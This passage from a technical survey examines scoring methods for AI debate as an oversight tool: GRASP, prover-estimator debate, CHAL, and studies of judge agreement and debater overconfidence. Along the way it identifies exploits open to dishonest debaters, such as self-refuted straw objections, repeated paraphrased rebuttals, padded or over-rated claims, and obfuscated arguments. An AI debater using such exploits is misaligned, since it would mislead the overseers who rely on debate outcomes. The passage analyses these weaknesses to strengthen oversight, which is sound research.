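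Bricman accepted that the preliminary results were poor and said that the aim had only been to get the ideas running. He would drop ArgRank for the time being and instead use a program to convert each debate into an argument graph. Established methods from computational argumentation would then pick the winner, and the model would train on the winning side's utterances. He remained interested in improving ArgRank with techniques that read a model's beliefs from its internal states. The book had suggested using estimates of those beliefs to give PageRank a better starting point than equal ranks. But the starting ranks have no effect on the final ones, so the estimates would help only if they also replaced the equal share, (1 − d)/n, that every utterance receives each time the computer applies the formula.

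*Have You Been Convinced?* (2026), by other researchers, takes an approach close to the one Bricman proposed. It uses gradual argumentation, the family of methods that includes DF-QuAD, to detect persuasive arguments in ChangeMyView, an online forum where people invite others to change their minds. In one version, every argument starts with a strength of 1. In another, a language model sets the starting strength by how relevant the argument is to the main point. This second version works less well for arguments that leave much unsaid. Attacks in such a graph weaken their targets, so refuting one objection doesn't strengthen another. But the paper uses the graph to predict what persuades people, and a method that does this well could still favour the wrong side of a debate.

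## GRASP: combining many small judgments into one ranking

Misra and colleagues published GRASP (Gradual Ranking with Attacks and Support Propagation) in May 2026. Like ArgRank, it starts from a language model's score for every ordered pair of utterances. In ArgRank, an attack only sends rank elsewhere, without weakening its target. GRASP's formula counts attacks directly against their targets, as the h-categoriser does, and gives an utterance extra credit for being defended. The strength it computes is a kind of structural robustness.

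### From attack scores to strengths

A judge model reads two utterances at a time and scores how strongly the first attacks the second. A score of 0 means that the first supports the second or has nothing to do with it, and a score of 1 means that it directly contradicts or strongly refutes it. If W(y→x) is the score for y attacking x, the defence that z gives x is

```
D(z→x) = the sum over y of W(z→y) × W(y→x)
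```

So z defends x by attacking whatever attacks x. If we write the scores as a matrix W, then D is W multiplied by itself, or W². The strength of x is

```
s(x) = (1 + β × defence) / (1 + α × attack)

attack  = the sum over y of W(y→x) × s(y)
defence = the sum over z of D(z→x) × s(z)
```

Since each strength depends on the others, GRASP starts every utterance with a strength of 1 and applies the formula repeatedly until the strengths settle. To damp each update, it adds 1 − γ times the old strength to γ times the newly calculated one. The default settings are α = 1, β = 0.6 and γ = 0.9.

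Suppose the judge gives a score of 1 to each of the three attacks in the bridge debate and 0 to every other pair. The strengths then change as follows:

| Update | a1 | a2 | b1 | b2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.580 | 1 | 0.550 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.623 | 1 | 0.505 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.637 | 1 | 0.501 | 1 |
| Settled | 0.64 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

The final value for a1 is (1 + 0.6) / (1 + 0.5 + 1) = 0.64, compared with 0.40 from the h-categoriser, because GRASP counts A's rebuttal twice. First, a2 halves the strength of b1, which raises a1 from 0.33 to 0.40. Then a2 is added to the numerator as a defender, which raises a1 from 0.40 to 0.64. Setting β to 0 removes this second effect and gives the same scores as the h-categoriser. The second effect also changes the ranking. The h-categoriser, DF-QuAD and ArgRank all put a1 last, but GRASP puts it above b1, even though A has not answered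 the point about the flood.

### When the strengths are sure to settle

Misra and colleagues prove that the strengths settle if α and β are small enough. Let ‖W‖ be the largest total of attack scores aimed at any one utterance, and let ‖D‖ be the corresponding total for defence. The conditions are

```
α ≤ 1 / (4 × ‖W‖)    and    β ≤ 1 / (4 × ‖D‖)
```

Under these conditions, updating any two sets of strengths between 0 and 2 once, without damping, shrinks the largest difference between them to at most three quarters of what it was. Repeated updates therefore lead to the same final strengths from any starting point in that range.

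The default settings can be far outside these bounds, and damping doesn't extend the guarantee. In the bridge debate, ‖W‖ is 2 and ‖D‖ is 1, so the theorem covers α up to 0.125 and β up to 0.25. In one of the study's debates, about technology monopolies, an argument has 12 attackers with an average score of 0.64, so the theorem covers α only up to about 0.033. The default is thirty times larger.

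This may not matter much in practice, since the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In a debate without loops the strengths always settle, and they also settled on every artificial graph the researchers tried. Keeping to the bounds wouldn't make the scores more sensible either. With α = 0.125 and β = 0.25, a1 would score 1.01 and come first in the bridge debate.

### Structural sufficiency

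Misra and colleagues call the quality that GRASP is meant to measure structural sufficiency. An argument is structurally sufficient if somebody has attacked each of its attackers. Theorists of argument already had a stricter notion, global sufficiency, which also requires an answer to objections that nobody raised but that the speaker could have anticipated. Four axioms follow from the definition:

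| Axiom | Requirement | Bridge debate |
|---|---|---|
| Attack sensitivity | An attacker that nobody has attacked makes its target insufficient | b2 makes a1 insufficient |
| Defence reinstatement | Attacking an attacker neutralises its attack | a2 neutralises b1 |
| Structural locality | An argument can affect only those it is linked to, directly or through others | a2 affects a1 through b1 |
| Baseline sufficiency | An argument without attackers is sufficient | a2 and b2 are sufficient |

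The definition considers only an utterance's attackers and whether they are attacked in turn. Suppose B had refuted a2 with a new utterance, b3, instead of mentioning the flood. Then a1 would count as sufficient because a2 attacks its only attacker, b1, even though a2 has itself been refuted. But b1 would also count as sufficient, so a claim and an objection to it would both pass. Dung's grounded labelling labels b1 "in" and a1 "out". GRASP also separates them, scoring b1 at 1.07 and a1 at 0.63, so here its scores are better than the definition they are based on.

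The definition is also of little use with a language model's scores unless someone sets a threshold for what counts as an attack. In the debate on technology monopolies, some judges gave more than 95% of the pairs a score above zero. If any score above zero counts as an attack, practically every attacker is itself attacked, so practically every argument is sufficient.

### How much credit a rebuttal should earn

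The setting of β decides whether objections that fail hurt the claim they were aimed at. In the table, each refuted objection has one unanswered rebuttal, and all attacks have a score of 1:

| Objections to the claim | β = 0 (h-categoriser) | β = 0.25 | β = 0.6 (default) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One, unanswered | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One, refuted | 0.67 | 0.83 | 1.07 |
| Two, refuted | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.10 |
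| Four, refuted | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.13 |

With the default, a claim that has survived an objection outranks an unchallenged one whenever the rebuttal to that objection has an attack score above about 0.88. This breaks the rule that unattacked arguments should rank above all attacked ones, which Bonzon and colleagues recommend as a basic requirement. But they also list a rival property from the literature, under which adding an objection together with its rebuttal improves an argument's rank. People who think a tested claim deserves more trust than an untested one will prefer the second property.

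In AI debate, the default β is useful because spurious objections backfire. But A could exploit this by raising feeble objections to its own claim and refuting them. In this table, refuted objections have no effect when β is 0.5. When β is 0.25, they lower the claim's score, but never by as much as one unanswered objection, which avoids the main fault of the h-categoriser and DF-QuAD. Either value looks safer than the default for training debaters.

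A second problem is that GRASP counts rebuttals without checking whether they add anything, and no value of β above zero solves this. If A attacks b1 with three rebuttals instead of one, a1's score rises to (1 + 1.8) / (1 + 0.25 + 1) = 1.24 under the default, making it the strongest utterance in the debate. This happens even if the three rebuttals are paraphrases of each other, and even though b2 is still unanswered.

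### Agreement among six judges

To test GRASP, Misra and colleagues had five language models, including GPT-5.2 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, write a dataset called StructDebate. It has 7,000 arguments in 300 debates on 50 motions, such as abolishing the minimum wage. Each of the 50 "pool" debates has 40 arguments that the models wrote independently, so none was written as a reply to another. In each of the 250 "multi-turn" debates, a single model argued both sides, writing 20 arguments in sequence.

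Six other models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 Chat, acted as judges. Each judge ranked the arguments holistically and also scored every ordered pair, and GRASP turned those scores into a second ranking. The researchers then measured agreement between the judges with Kendall's τ, the share of argument pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. In a third condition, the judges again ranked the arguments holistically, but the researchers explained structural sufficiency in the prompt and told them to rank by it.

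| Agreement between judges | Holistic: pool / multi-turn | Holistic with definition: pool / multi-turn | GRASP: pool / multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's τ | 0.337 / 0.309 | 0.393 / 0.064 | 0.623 / 0.626 |
| Pairs in opposite orders | 33% / 35% | 30% / 47% | 19% / 19% |
| Overlap of top three | 0.385 / 0.410 | 0.208 / 0.251 | 0.509 / 0.487 |
| Overlap of top five | 0.417 / 0.474 | 0.235 / 0.298 | 0.574 / 0.619 |

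GRASP roughly doubles τ, but the improvement at the top of the ranking is smaller. Two judges still share only about half of their top three arguments, which matters to an overseer deciding which few arguments to check. GRASP also brought the judge furthest from the consensus closer to it. In the pool debates, that judge's ranking differed from the consensus on an average of 204 pairs of arguments with holistic ranking and 116 with GRASP.

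Explaining the criterion to the judges hardly helped in the pool debates and almost eliminated their agreement in the multi-turn ones. Two other attempts to improve the holistic prompt also lowered τ. However, one of the results for judges who received the explanation can't be right. The paper reports that, in the pool debates, the judge furthest from the consensus differed from it on an average of about 3,597 pairs, but 40 arguments make only 780 pairs. The researchers may have processed these rankings incorrectly, so the loss of agreement in the multi-turn debates needs checking. The prompt also didn't ask the judges to list the attacks before ranking, a step that had helped the models in the study by Sanayei and colleagues.

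The six judges agreed more in their attack scores than in their holistic rankings. For most pairs of judges, the correlation between their attack matrices was between 0.55 and 0.95. Judges with more similar matrices also tended to produce more similar GRASP rankings.

### Whether the propagation is needed

Unlike holistic ranking, GRASP has the judge answer many small questions and uses a formula to pass strength through the graph. The obvious way to separate the effects of these two differences is to apply simpler formulas to the same attack scores. Misra and colleagues did not report the agreement such formulas produce on StructDebate, but another of their results comes close to answering the question.

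The researchers compared each ranking with the order of the arguments by total incoming attack, which is the sum of each argument's column in the matrix. For standard GRASP, the correlation in the pool debates was −0.955, and they take the minus sign to mean that heavily attacked arguments rank low. A variant that first scales down all the attack scores had a correlation of −1.000, so its ranking is practically the same as ranking by column sums. Agreement between judges (τ) was 0.604 for this variant, 0.623 for standard GRASP and 0.337 for holistic ranking. More than nine tenths of GRASP's improvement over holistic ranking therefore seems to come from asking about pairs and adding up the answers.

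This isn't surprising, because in a debate of 40 arguments each total combines 39 scores, and many of their errors cancel out. The holistic judge reads the debate once and gives one answer. Across all debates, the six judges gave about a million attack scores (380 for each multi-turn debate and 1,560 for each pool debate) but only 1,800 holistic rankings. The study doesn't compare GRASP with a fairer baseline, in which a judge picks the stronger argument in every pair and the arguments are ranked by their wins.

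The propagation did matter in a separate test on small artificial graphs, where the researchers had worked out which arguments should outrank which. GRASP got 0.3% of these orderings wrong, compared with 7.1% for GRASP without the defence term and 22.8% for sorting by total incoming attack. But the orderings come from structural sufficiency, which defines defence as attacking an attacker, just as GRASP does, so the test favours GRASP. The test shows that the formula does roughly what its designers wanted on graphs with few links. Propagation also gives debaters a reason to rebut objections, because under simple addition a1 has a total of 2 against it whether or not A answers b1.

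On graphs with many links, GRASP's default settings can rank heavily attacked arguments above ones that nobody attacks. Suppose each side has ten arguments, each of which attacks all ten of its opponents with a score of 0.4. Every argument then has so many indirect defenders that its score settles at about 2.0. An extra remark that nobody attacks still gets 1 and comes last. An argument that receives half as much attack as the others also ranks below them. The paper reports the opposite pattern, and the highly ranked arguments it prints do seem to have attracted little attack. The difference may arise because real attack scores are less even than these, or because the experiments used some scaling that the paper doesn't describe. Anyone using GRASP on a long debate should first check that less-attacked arguments rank higher.

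### Why agreement is not accuracy

Agreement between judges, measured by τ, doesn't show that a ranking is correct. A method that put the arguments in alphabetical order would have a τ of 1. Reversing every judge's ranking leaves τ unchanged, so τ can't show whether the ranking is upside down. It can't show which value of β is right either, since changing β from 0.6 to 0.25 and γ from 0.9 to 0.6 changed τ by less than 0.001, even though the change in β reverses the effect of refuted objections on a claim.

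Some of the agreement may also have a simple cause, such as one side's arguments tending to get higher attack scores. If all six judges put every argument for the motion above every argument against it, and agreed on nothing else, τ would be about 0.5. Misra and colleagues break the results down by theme, such as economic or moral arguments, but not by side. The five arguments they print as examples of near-unanimous high ranks all favour the motion, though this may be a coincidence.

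One of these examples suggests that GRASP can also rank irrelevant arguments too highly. In a debate on giving young people's votes more weight, the argument that blockchain voting platforms could prevent tampering ranked between 1st and 3rd for every judge under GRASP. The same judges' holistic rankings put it between 17th and 39th out of 40. The researchers present this as a case where GRASP finds a structurally important argument that holistic judges miss, but the holistic judges may well have been right. The argument hardly bears on whether young people should have more say, and opponents of the motion have little reason to contradict it. Its average incoming attack was only 0.17. Similarly, in the bridge debate, B's irrelevant complaint that the bridge went over budget would score 1 if A ignored it.

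The only direct test of accuracy used the website iDebate, where editors have paired each point with a counterpoint. Misra and colleagues took 152 such pairs from 12 pages and checked whether judge models gave the counterpoint a higher attack score than the other arguments on the page. The average score was 0.756 for the right counterpoint and 0.382 for the others. A randomly chosen counterpoint scored higher than a randomly chosen other argument 82.9% of the time. A judge that recognised only which side an argument was on would manage about 75%, because half of the other arguments are on the same side as the point. The judges' scores reflected more than sides, since they put the right counterpoint first for 23% of points, compared with about 8% for guessing among the opposing arguments. These results support using language models to find attacks, but nobody has compared the final GRASP rankings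 with human judgments of structural sufficiency.

Judges can also agree because they make the same mistake. In the bridge debate, b2 doesn't contradict a1, so judge models that look for contradiction might all give b2's attack on a1 a score of 0.1. Then a1 would score 1.6 / 1.6 = 1, the same as a2 and b2, and all the judges would have missed the best objection to reopening the bridge.

Language models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. The overlap was larger for more accurate models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with another kind of automated judge and reports that the judges agreed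 with each other more than with human labels.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth. If n judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, the effective number is

```
n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)
```

Hossain and colleagues asked models which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right more than 90% of the time on one benchmark, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. A panel of six frontier models was equivalent to 1.9. Adding five weaker models raised this to 3.8, because the weaker models made different mistakes. Hossain and colleagues did not test attack scores, where errors may be more or less correlated. Still, similar rankings from six language models are probably much weaker evidence than similar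 rankings from six people who judged independently.

### Structural strength and persuasion

Misra and colleagues also tested whether GRASP predicts which side an audience finds more convincing. They used 6,967 debates from an online debating site where readers had voted, after removing those with forfeits, ties or too few votes. They added up the GRASP scores of each side's arguments and predicted that the side with the higher total had won. This prediction was right in 49.3% of the 5,717 debates set aside for testing. Always choosing the side against the motion would be right in about 59% of the whole collection. The difference between the two totals was also unrelated to the margin of votes (ρ = −0.009).

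The researchers conclude that structural strength and persuasion are different things, which is very likely true. But this test gives only weak support for that conclusion, because the attack scores came from RoBERTa-large-MNLI, an older and much smaller natural language inference model, rather than from the six judges. If its scores were mostly noise, GRASP would fail to predict the votes whatever the real relation between structure and persuasion. The h-categoriser and the other simple formulas also came close to 50% with the same scores. *Learnable Multi-Attribute Gradual Semantics for Predicting Persuasion in Argumentative Debates* (Pireaud, David and colleagues, 2026) proposes predicting persuasion by fitting the formula to data instead, using graphs of 600 debates.

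Misra and colleagues suggest using GRASP for auditing, to flag arguments that people find convincing but that hold up poorly against the attacks on them. An auditor can trace a low score to particular attacks and reread those pairs, which is impossible with a holistic ranking. The number of scores grows with the square of the number of utterances, so doubling the length of a debate roughly quadruples the scoring needed. This makes human judging impractical for all but short debates, unless someone first filters out unrelated pairs. GRASP also ranks only arguments, so choosing a winner takes a further step. For the online debates, the researchers added up each side's scores, which is only one way to do it and favours whichever side says more.

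## Strength as a probability that debaters must defend

None of the scoring methods above penalizes anyone for a wrong number, so a judge can give b2 a strength of 0.9 or 0.1 and lose nothing. In the two methods below, each claim has a number that the other side can dispute. Prover-estimator debate takes points from a debater whose probabilities turn out to be wrong. CHAL makes a debater lower the rating of its own claim after losing an exchange about it.

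### Obfuscated arguments

Prover-estimator debate is a response to the problem in the 100-step calculation, where B knows that the result is wrong but can't find the faulty step. Beth Barnes described this in 2020 as the obfuscated arguments problem, after running into it in debates between people. It affects recursive debate, where the opponent keeps picking which part of a claim to dispute next (as in the prime-counting example), because a dishonest debater can split an easy question into hard ones. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, makes solving this problem one of the conditions for relying on debate.

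*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) uses an example from Barnes. Suppose x is the product of two enormous primes and A claims that x is itself prime. Both debaters can run a fast test and see that A is wrong. But A splits the numbers below x into ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor of x. To say which of these claims is false, B would have to factor x, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that, so B has to guess.

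Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by having the debaters write out the whole argument in a form the judge could check. This gives up the main attraction of recursive debate, where the debaters only need to spell out one small part of it.

### Estimating where the error is

Brown-Cohen and colleagues no longer ask B to find the error. A, the prover, says whether the main claim is true, and B, the estimator, gives a probability that it is. Each round then has four steps:

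1. A says whether B's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right.
2. A splits the claim into subclaims.
3. B gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to fail together.
4. A picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim.

In the last round, the judge checks the current claim directly. A must first state the facts the claim rests on without seeing the rest of the debate, so that A can't adjust them to fit the argument. A claim's strength is the probability B assigns to it being true.

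The rounds count down from d to 0, and A's payoff is the sum of these amounts:

```
at the start:   r^(d+1) if a random draw from B's first estimate
                agrees with A's answer, otherwise 0
in round k:     r^k × s × (c − p)
in round 0:     s × (j − p)
```

Here p is B's estimate for the current claim, and s is 1 if A called it too low, −1 if too high and 0 if about right. The computer gets c by drawing answers to the subclaims from B's new probabilities and checking whether the current claim follows (1) or not (0). On average, c − p measures how far B's new estimates disagree with the old one. The judge's answer, j, is also 1 or 0. The factor r is below 1, which makes later rounds worth more. B receives the negative of A's payoff.

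In the 100-step calculation, B can now give the conclusion a probability of 0 and say that exactly one step is wrong, with every step equally likely to be the wrong one. Each step then has a 0.99 probability of being right, and the estimates are consistent. Suppose A picks a step and says that 0.99 is too low. A gains 0.01 if the step is right and loses 0.99 if it is wrong, which averages 0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0. Saying that 0.99 is too high also averages 0. A can gain on average only if it knows where the error is, so it gains nothing from an error hidden from both debaters.

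### Stable and unstable arguments

However, B could give the same estimates if the calculation were correct. An honest A would then gain 0.01 in the last round, hardly more than the 0 for a wrong calculation. To rule out such cases, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require an honest prover's argument to be stable. Suppose the answer to each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion is then wrong with probability at most ρ × ε, for every ε and however the errors are correlated.

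Suppose the bridge is safe and A can show this in two ways. One is a calculation with nine steps, all of which must be right. The other is a set of reports by nine inspectors, of which only a majority must be right. If each subclaim has a 10% chance of being wrong, the calculation can fail up to 90% of the time if no two errors occur together, so its ρ is 9. The reports fail only if at least five are wrong at once, which can happen at most 18% of the time, so their ρ is 9/5 = 1.8.

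Now let B bluff by giving the main claim a probability of only 0.1 and each subclaim 0.9. With one split (d = 1) and r = 1/1.8, an honest A's average payoff is:

| Part of A's payoff | B is honest | B bluffs about the calculation | B bluffs about the reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.309 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| Consistency of B's estimates | 0 | 0 | 0.400 |
| Judge's check | 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
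| Total | 0.309 | 0.131 | 0.531 |

The bluff works against the calculation. B claims a 90% chance that exactly one step is wrong, which agrees with the 0.1 for the conclusion, so A gains little. If the reports are used instead, B loses more by bluffing than by being honest, because even the most pessimistic combination of errors leaves the conclusion with a probability of 0.82, which contradicts B's 0.1. B could restore consistency by lowering every report to 0.5, but would then lose 0.5 at the judge's check, and A's total would again be 0.531.

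Setting r to 1/9 instead would protect the honest calculation by making B's bluff fail, but it would also reduce A's payoff against an honest B from 0.309 to 0.012. Small payoffs matter in training because Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that a useful signal takes on the order of ρ^d debates. With five rounds of splitting, that is about 19 debates for ρ = 1.8 and 59,000 for ρ = 9, which is no better than splitting every claim nine ways and letting B choose a subclaim at random each time.

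Arguments that rest on many separate pieces of evidence tend to be stable. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most studies support it has ρ = 4, since a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. A mathematical proof is usually unstable because one wrong step invalidates it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer verify mathematical subclaims and using their protocol for the rest.

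### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem gives a lower limit for honest provers and an upper limit for all provers:

```
honest prover:   average payoff ≥ 1 / ρ^(d+1)
any prover:      average payoff ≤ P / ρ^(d+1) + η
```

P is the share of questions that the prover answers correctly, and η is an allowance that B can shrink by computing more. The first limit holds against any estimator, but requires that A's argument be ρ-stable and that A know the answer to every subclaim. It may fail on a small share of questions where these conditions don't hold. The second limit requires neither condition. For each prover, some estimator not much larger than the prover keeps the payoff this low. If A answers 60% of questions correctly, B can limit A's payoff to 60% of the guaranteed honest payoff, plus η.

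A therefore does best by answering correctly, as long as B adapts to A's strategy. This is a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits first and the other responds. In training, it means updating B, the estimator, several times for each update of A, the prover.

The proof constructs B's estimates step by step, starting with equal probabilities for all combinations of answers. If A has any test that can tell these estimates from the truth on average, the proof corrects them in the direction the test indicates, and repeats this until no such test remains. This takes only a limited number of corrections. Nobody could carry out the procedure, because each correction uses the true answers. The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists, but does not show that training would find it.

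What counts as "not much larger" also depends on how many subclaims A splits each claim into. The limit on B's size contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and about 134 million for nine, so in practice A has to split each claim into only a few subclaims.

B ends up with probabilities that A can't improve on, but they may not be close to the truth on any particular question. In the 100-step calculation, B is playing well even though it gives the faulty step a probability of 0.99. An overseer should therefore trust the average payoff over many debates more than the strength of any one claim.

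### Replies and a first experiment

Barnes was impressed by the mathematics but doubts that it changes much. She writes, in a reply to *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a summary of the first version, that the protocol doesn't solve the examples in her original description. Her problem was to tell honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and anyone could already be safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She also objects that the stability condition excludes any argument in which errors add up.

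The 2026 revision of the paper corrected an error in the main theorem by changing the definition of stability. Barnes's objection still applies, because an argument whose steps must all be right has a ρ equal to the number of steps, as the nine-step calculation shows. Jacob Pfau, another researcher, thinks most people who know about obfuscation should still count the result as real progress, because it lets a debater defeat a dishonest argument without finding the flaw. Both are right about the 100-step example, since A no longer wins with a wrong calculation but can't gain much from a correct one either.

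How much this matters depends on how often honest debaters can find stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and Irving report that enough independent evidence always makes a stable argument possible, but they ask whether a judge can tell that the evidence is independent. If all nine inspectors relied on the same faulty sensor, their reports together would be little better evidence than a single report.

Other replies question the assumptions about the debaters and the judge. One reader asks what happens if A knows where the flaw is and B doesn't. Irving answers that the protocol needs B to be a similar model with access to what A knows, and that a much stronger A could hide things. Charlie Steiner describes a judge who finds any negative-sounding claim improbable. A words the subclaims, so A could make the judge contradict himself, and B would lose points either for disagreeing with the judge or for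 being inconsistent. Irving accepts that systematic human error can defeat the method.

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) describes the first attempt to train language models with the protocol. Two copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, debated answers to questions about long passages, and stronger models acted as the judge. Training updated the estimator after every batch of debates and the prover after every fifth, for up to 100 batches. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover hardly changed from the original model. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better. In a sample debate with the 3B model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave everything a probability near 0.5.

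Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the game's incentives and the way models learn, and argue that scale alone doesn't explain it. Their experiment can't settle this. The prover received at most about 20 updates in the main run, and the judge's answers were noisy. The estimator also learned directly from the judge's answers to the subclaims, instead of from its losses to the prover as the protocol specifies, so the experiment did not test whether a prover's challenges can correct an estimator. The debates were shallow, and none was designed to contain an obfuscated argument.

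### CHAL: debaters who rate their own claims

*Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (Giovannelli and Kent, 2026) deals with questions such as whether free will exists, where no judge can check the answer. In its system, CHAL (the Council of Hierarchical Agentic Language), each debater is a language model with an assigned outlook, such as empiricist or skeptic. Each debater writes down its definitions, assumptions, evidence and claims, and gives each one a strength from 0 to 1. All debaters use the same scale, on which 0.5 means evenly balanced and 0.9 means roughly a 10% chance of being wrong.

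Debaters challenge items in each other's lists, and the owner refutes the challenge, concedes or defers. A judge, called the adjudicator, then scores both sides of the exchange from 0 to 1 for logic and for ethics, and combines the scores with weights that add up to 1:

```
score = (logic weight × logic score) + (ethics weight × ethics score)

critique valid:   challenger's score − defender's score ≥ τ
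rebuttal valid:   defender's score − challenger's score ≥ τ
unresolved:       otherwise
```

Suppose A gives a strength of 0.8 to the claim that the bridge can carry traffic because it passed the May load test. B objects that the test came before the June flood. A replies that ambulances need the bridge to reach the hospital quickly. This is a serious moral consideration, but it doesn't answer the objection. Say the adjudicator gives B 0.8 for logic and 0.5 for ethics, and gives A 0.4 and 0.9. With τ = 0.1, the verdict depends on the weights:

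| Logic weight | Ethics weight | B's score | A's score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 | critique valid |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.55 | critique valid |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.65 | unresolved |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 | rebuttal valid |

If the critique is valid, A must weaken its position and record the objection as one it hasn't fully answered. A writes the change itself, and might lower the claim from 0.8 to 0.5. If the exchange is unresolved, A records an open question. If the rebuttal is valid, the strength rises by a fixed amount:

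```
new strength = the smallest of: old strength + 0.02,
                                original strength + 0.15,
                                1
```

The items that support the claim rise too. After every change, the system lowers any claim that is stronger than the weakest item it depends on. This cap is a poor substitute for probability. If every step of the 100-step calculation has a strength of 0.99, the conclusion could also keep 0.99, although it is more likely wrong than right. Conversely, a claim with one excellent piece of evidence loses strength if its owner lists a second, weaker piece.

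The strength of the debater's overall position, the thesis, is the average strength of its claims multiplied by n/(n + 1), where n is the number of claims. Suppose A's only other claim, that inspectors found no damage in July, has a strength of 0.6. The thesis then starts at 0.7 × 2/3 = 0.47, and lowering the first claim to 0.5 reduces it to 0.37. Debaters try to maximize the strength of their thesis, and the system shows them which changes would raise it most.

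The formula is the same as adding up the strengths and dividing by n + 1, so a new claim raises the thesis's strength whenever the claim is stronger than the thesis. With the thesis at 0.37, A would benefit from adding a claim with a strength of 0.4, which the scale describes as having more reasons to doubt than to believe. Restating the inspection claim twice, at 0.6 each time, would bring the thesis back to 0.46. An opponent may object to the repetition, but the formula doesn't penalize it. The formula also limits a thesis with a single claim to 0.5, even if the claim is certain, so we can't read the result as a probability.

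Giovannelli and Kent tested the system with OpenAI's o4-mini in every role. An empiricist and a supernaturalist held ten five-round debates on free will under each setting. The empiricist came out ahead when the adjudicator scored only logic or weighed logic and ethics together. The supernaturalist came out ahead with similar arguments when the adjudicator scored only ethics, by a standard based on universal duties. Adding a third debater, who started from first-person experience, made every debater's final position vary less between runs.

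The first result shows that the strengths depend heavily on the adjudicator's values, much as in the ambulance example. The second shows greater agreement between runs, but the runs could all still be wrong. Giovannelli and Kent don't claim otherwise. By "truth" they mean the most defensible position, and they doubt that such questions have an objectively correct answer.

### When debaters are overconfident

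Language models tend to overrate their chances in a debate. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025), ten models debated six policy motions. After each of three speeches, both debaters privately bet from 0 to 100 on winning. Only one side can win, so well-calibrated bets would average 50. The first row of the table covers debates between different models, and the other rows cover debates in which each model faced a copy of itself.

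| Setting | Opening bet | Rebuttal bet | Closing bet | Both sides end above 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9 | 77.7 | 83.3 | 61.7% |
| Same model | 64.1 | 69.1 | 75.2 | 35.0% |
| Same model, told its chance is 50% | 50.0 | 55.8 | 57.1 | 0% |
| Same model, bets public | 63.5 | 69.4 | 74.2 | 33.3% |

Confidence rose in every setting, even though the debaters were reading objections to their case. College debaters in an earlier study were also overconfident, averaging 65%, but varied much more. The bets may overstate the models' confidence, because the prompts told the models to think of the numbers as dollars, and someone with slightly better than even odds might reasonably bet a lot. The models, such as o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are also old by now. A debater can also be sure of winning without being sure that its claims are true.

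Prover-estimator debate gives some protection against overconfidence because the opponent, B, sets the probabilities of A's claims, so A can't raise them just by being sure. If B gives 0.8 to claims that are right 80% of the time, A gains nothing on average by objecting that this is too low. If B gives them 0.95, A can object that this is too high and gain 0.15 on average when the judge checks. But A has to notice the mistake. If A and B are copies of one model and overrate the same claims, A has no reason to object and B loses nothing. Irving's requirement that the debaters be similar makes such shared errors more likely.

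In CHAL, the debaters rate their own claims, so overconfidence enters the scores directly. The rules prevent the steady rise that Prasad and Nguyen observed, since a debater can't increase the strength of an existing claim without winning an exchange about it. Opponents can also attack a rating as higher than the evidence warrants. But a claim that nobody challenges keeps the strength its owner gave it, and that first rating also limits later increases. A claim that starts at 0.6 can never rise above 0.75, while one that starts at 0.8 can reach 0.95. A debater that wants a strong thesis therefore has good reason to rate it high at the start and leave opponents to challenge the rating.

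## From scores of utterances to a score for each debater

Once every utterance has a strength, we still need an attribution rule to determine which debater is ahead. The simplest rules take the mean or the sum of the strengths of each debater's utterances. Others are based only on the strength of the main claim (a1 in the bridge debate). They either use that strength directly or calculate how much each utterance raised or lowered it.

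With h-categoriser strengths, A's utterances score 0.4 and 1, and B's score 0.5 and 1. B leads by 0.75 to 0.70 on the mean and by 1.5 to 1.4 on the sum. The result depends on how we calculated the strengths:

| Propagation rule | A's mean | B's mean | Strength of a1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded labelling (in = 1, out = 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| h-categoriser | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| DF-QuAD, base scores of 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
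| GRASP, default settings | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.64 |

GRASP and the h-categoriser differ only on a1, which is enough to make A the winner. Himeur, Yun and colleagues give a similar example, with three speakers and ten arguments, in *Assessing the Impact of Agents in Weighted Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks*. One speaker has the most influence on the argument in question under DF-QuAD, but another does under a different propagation rule.

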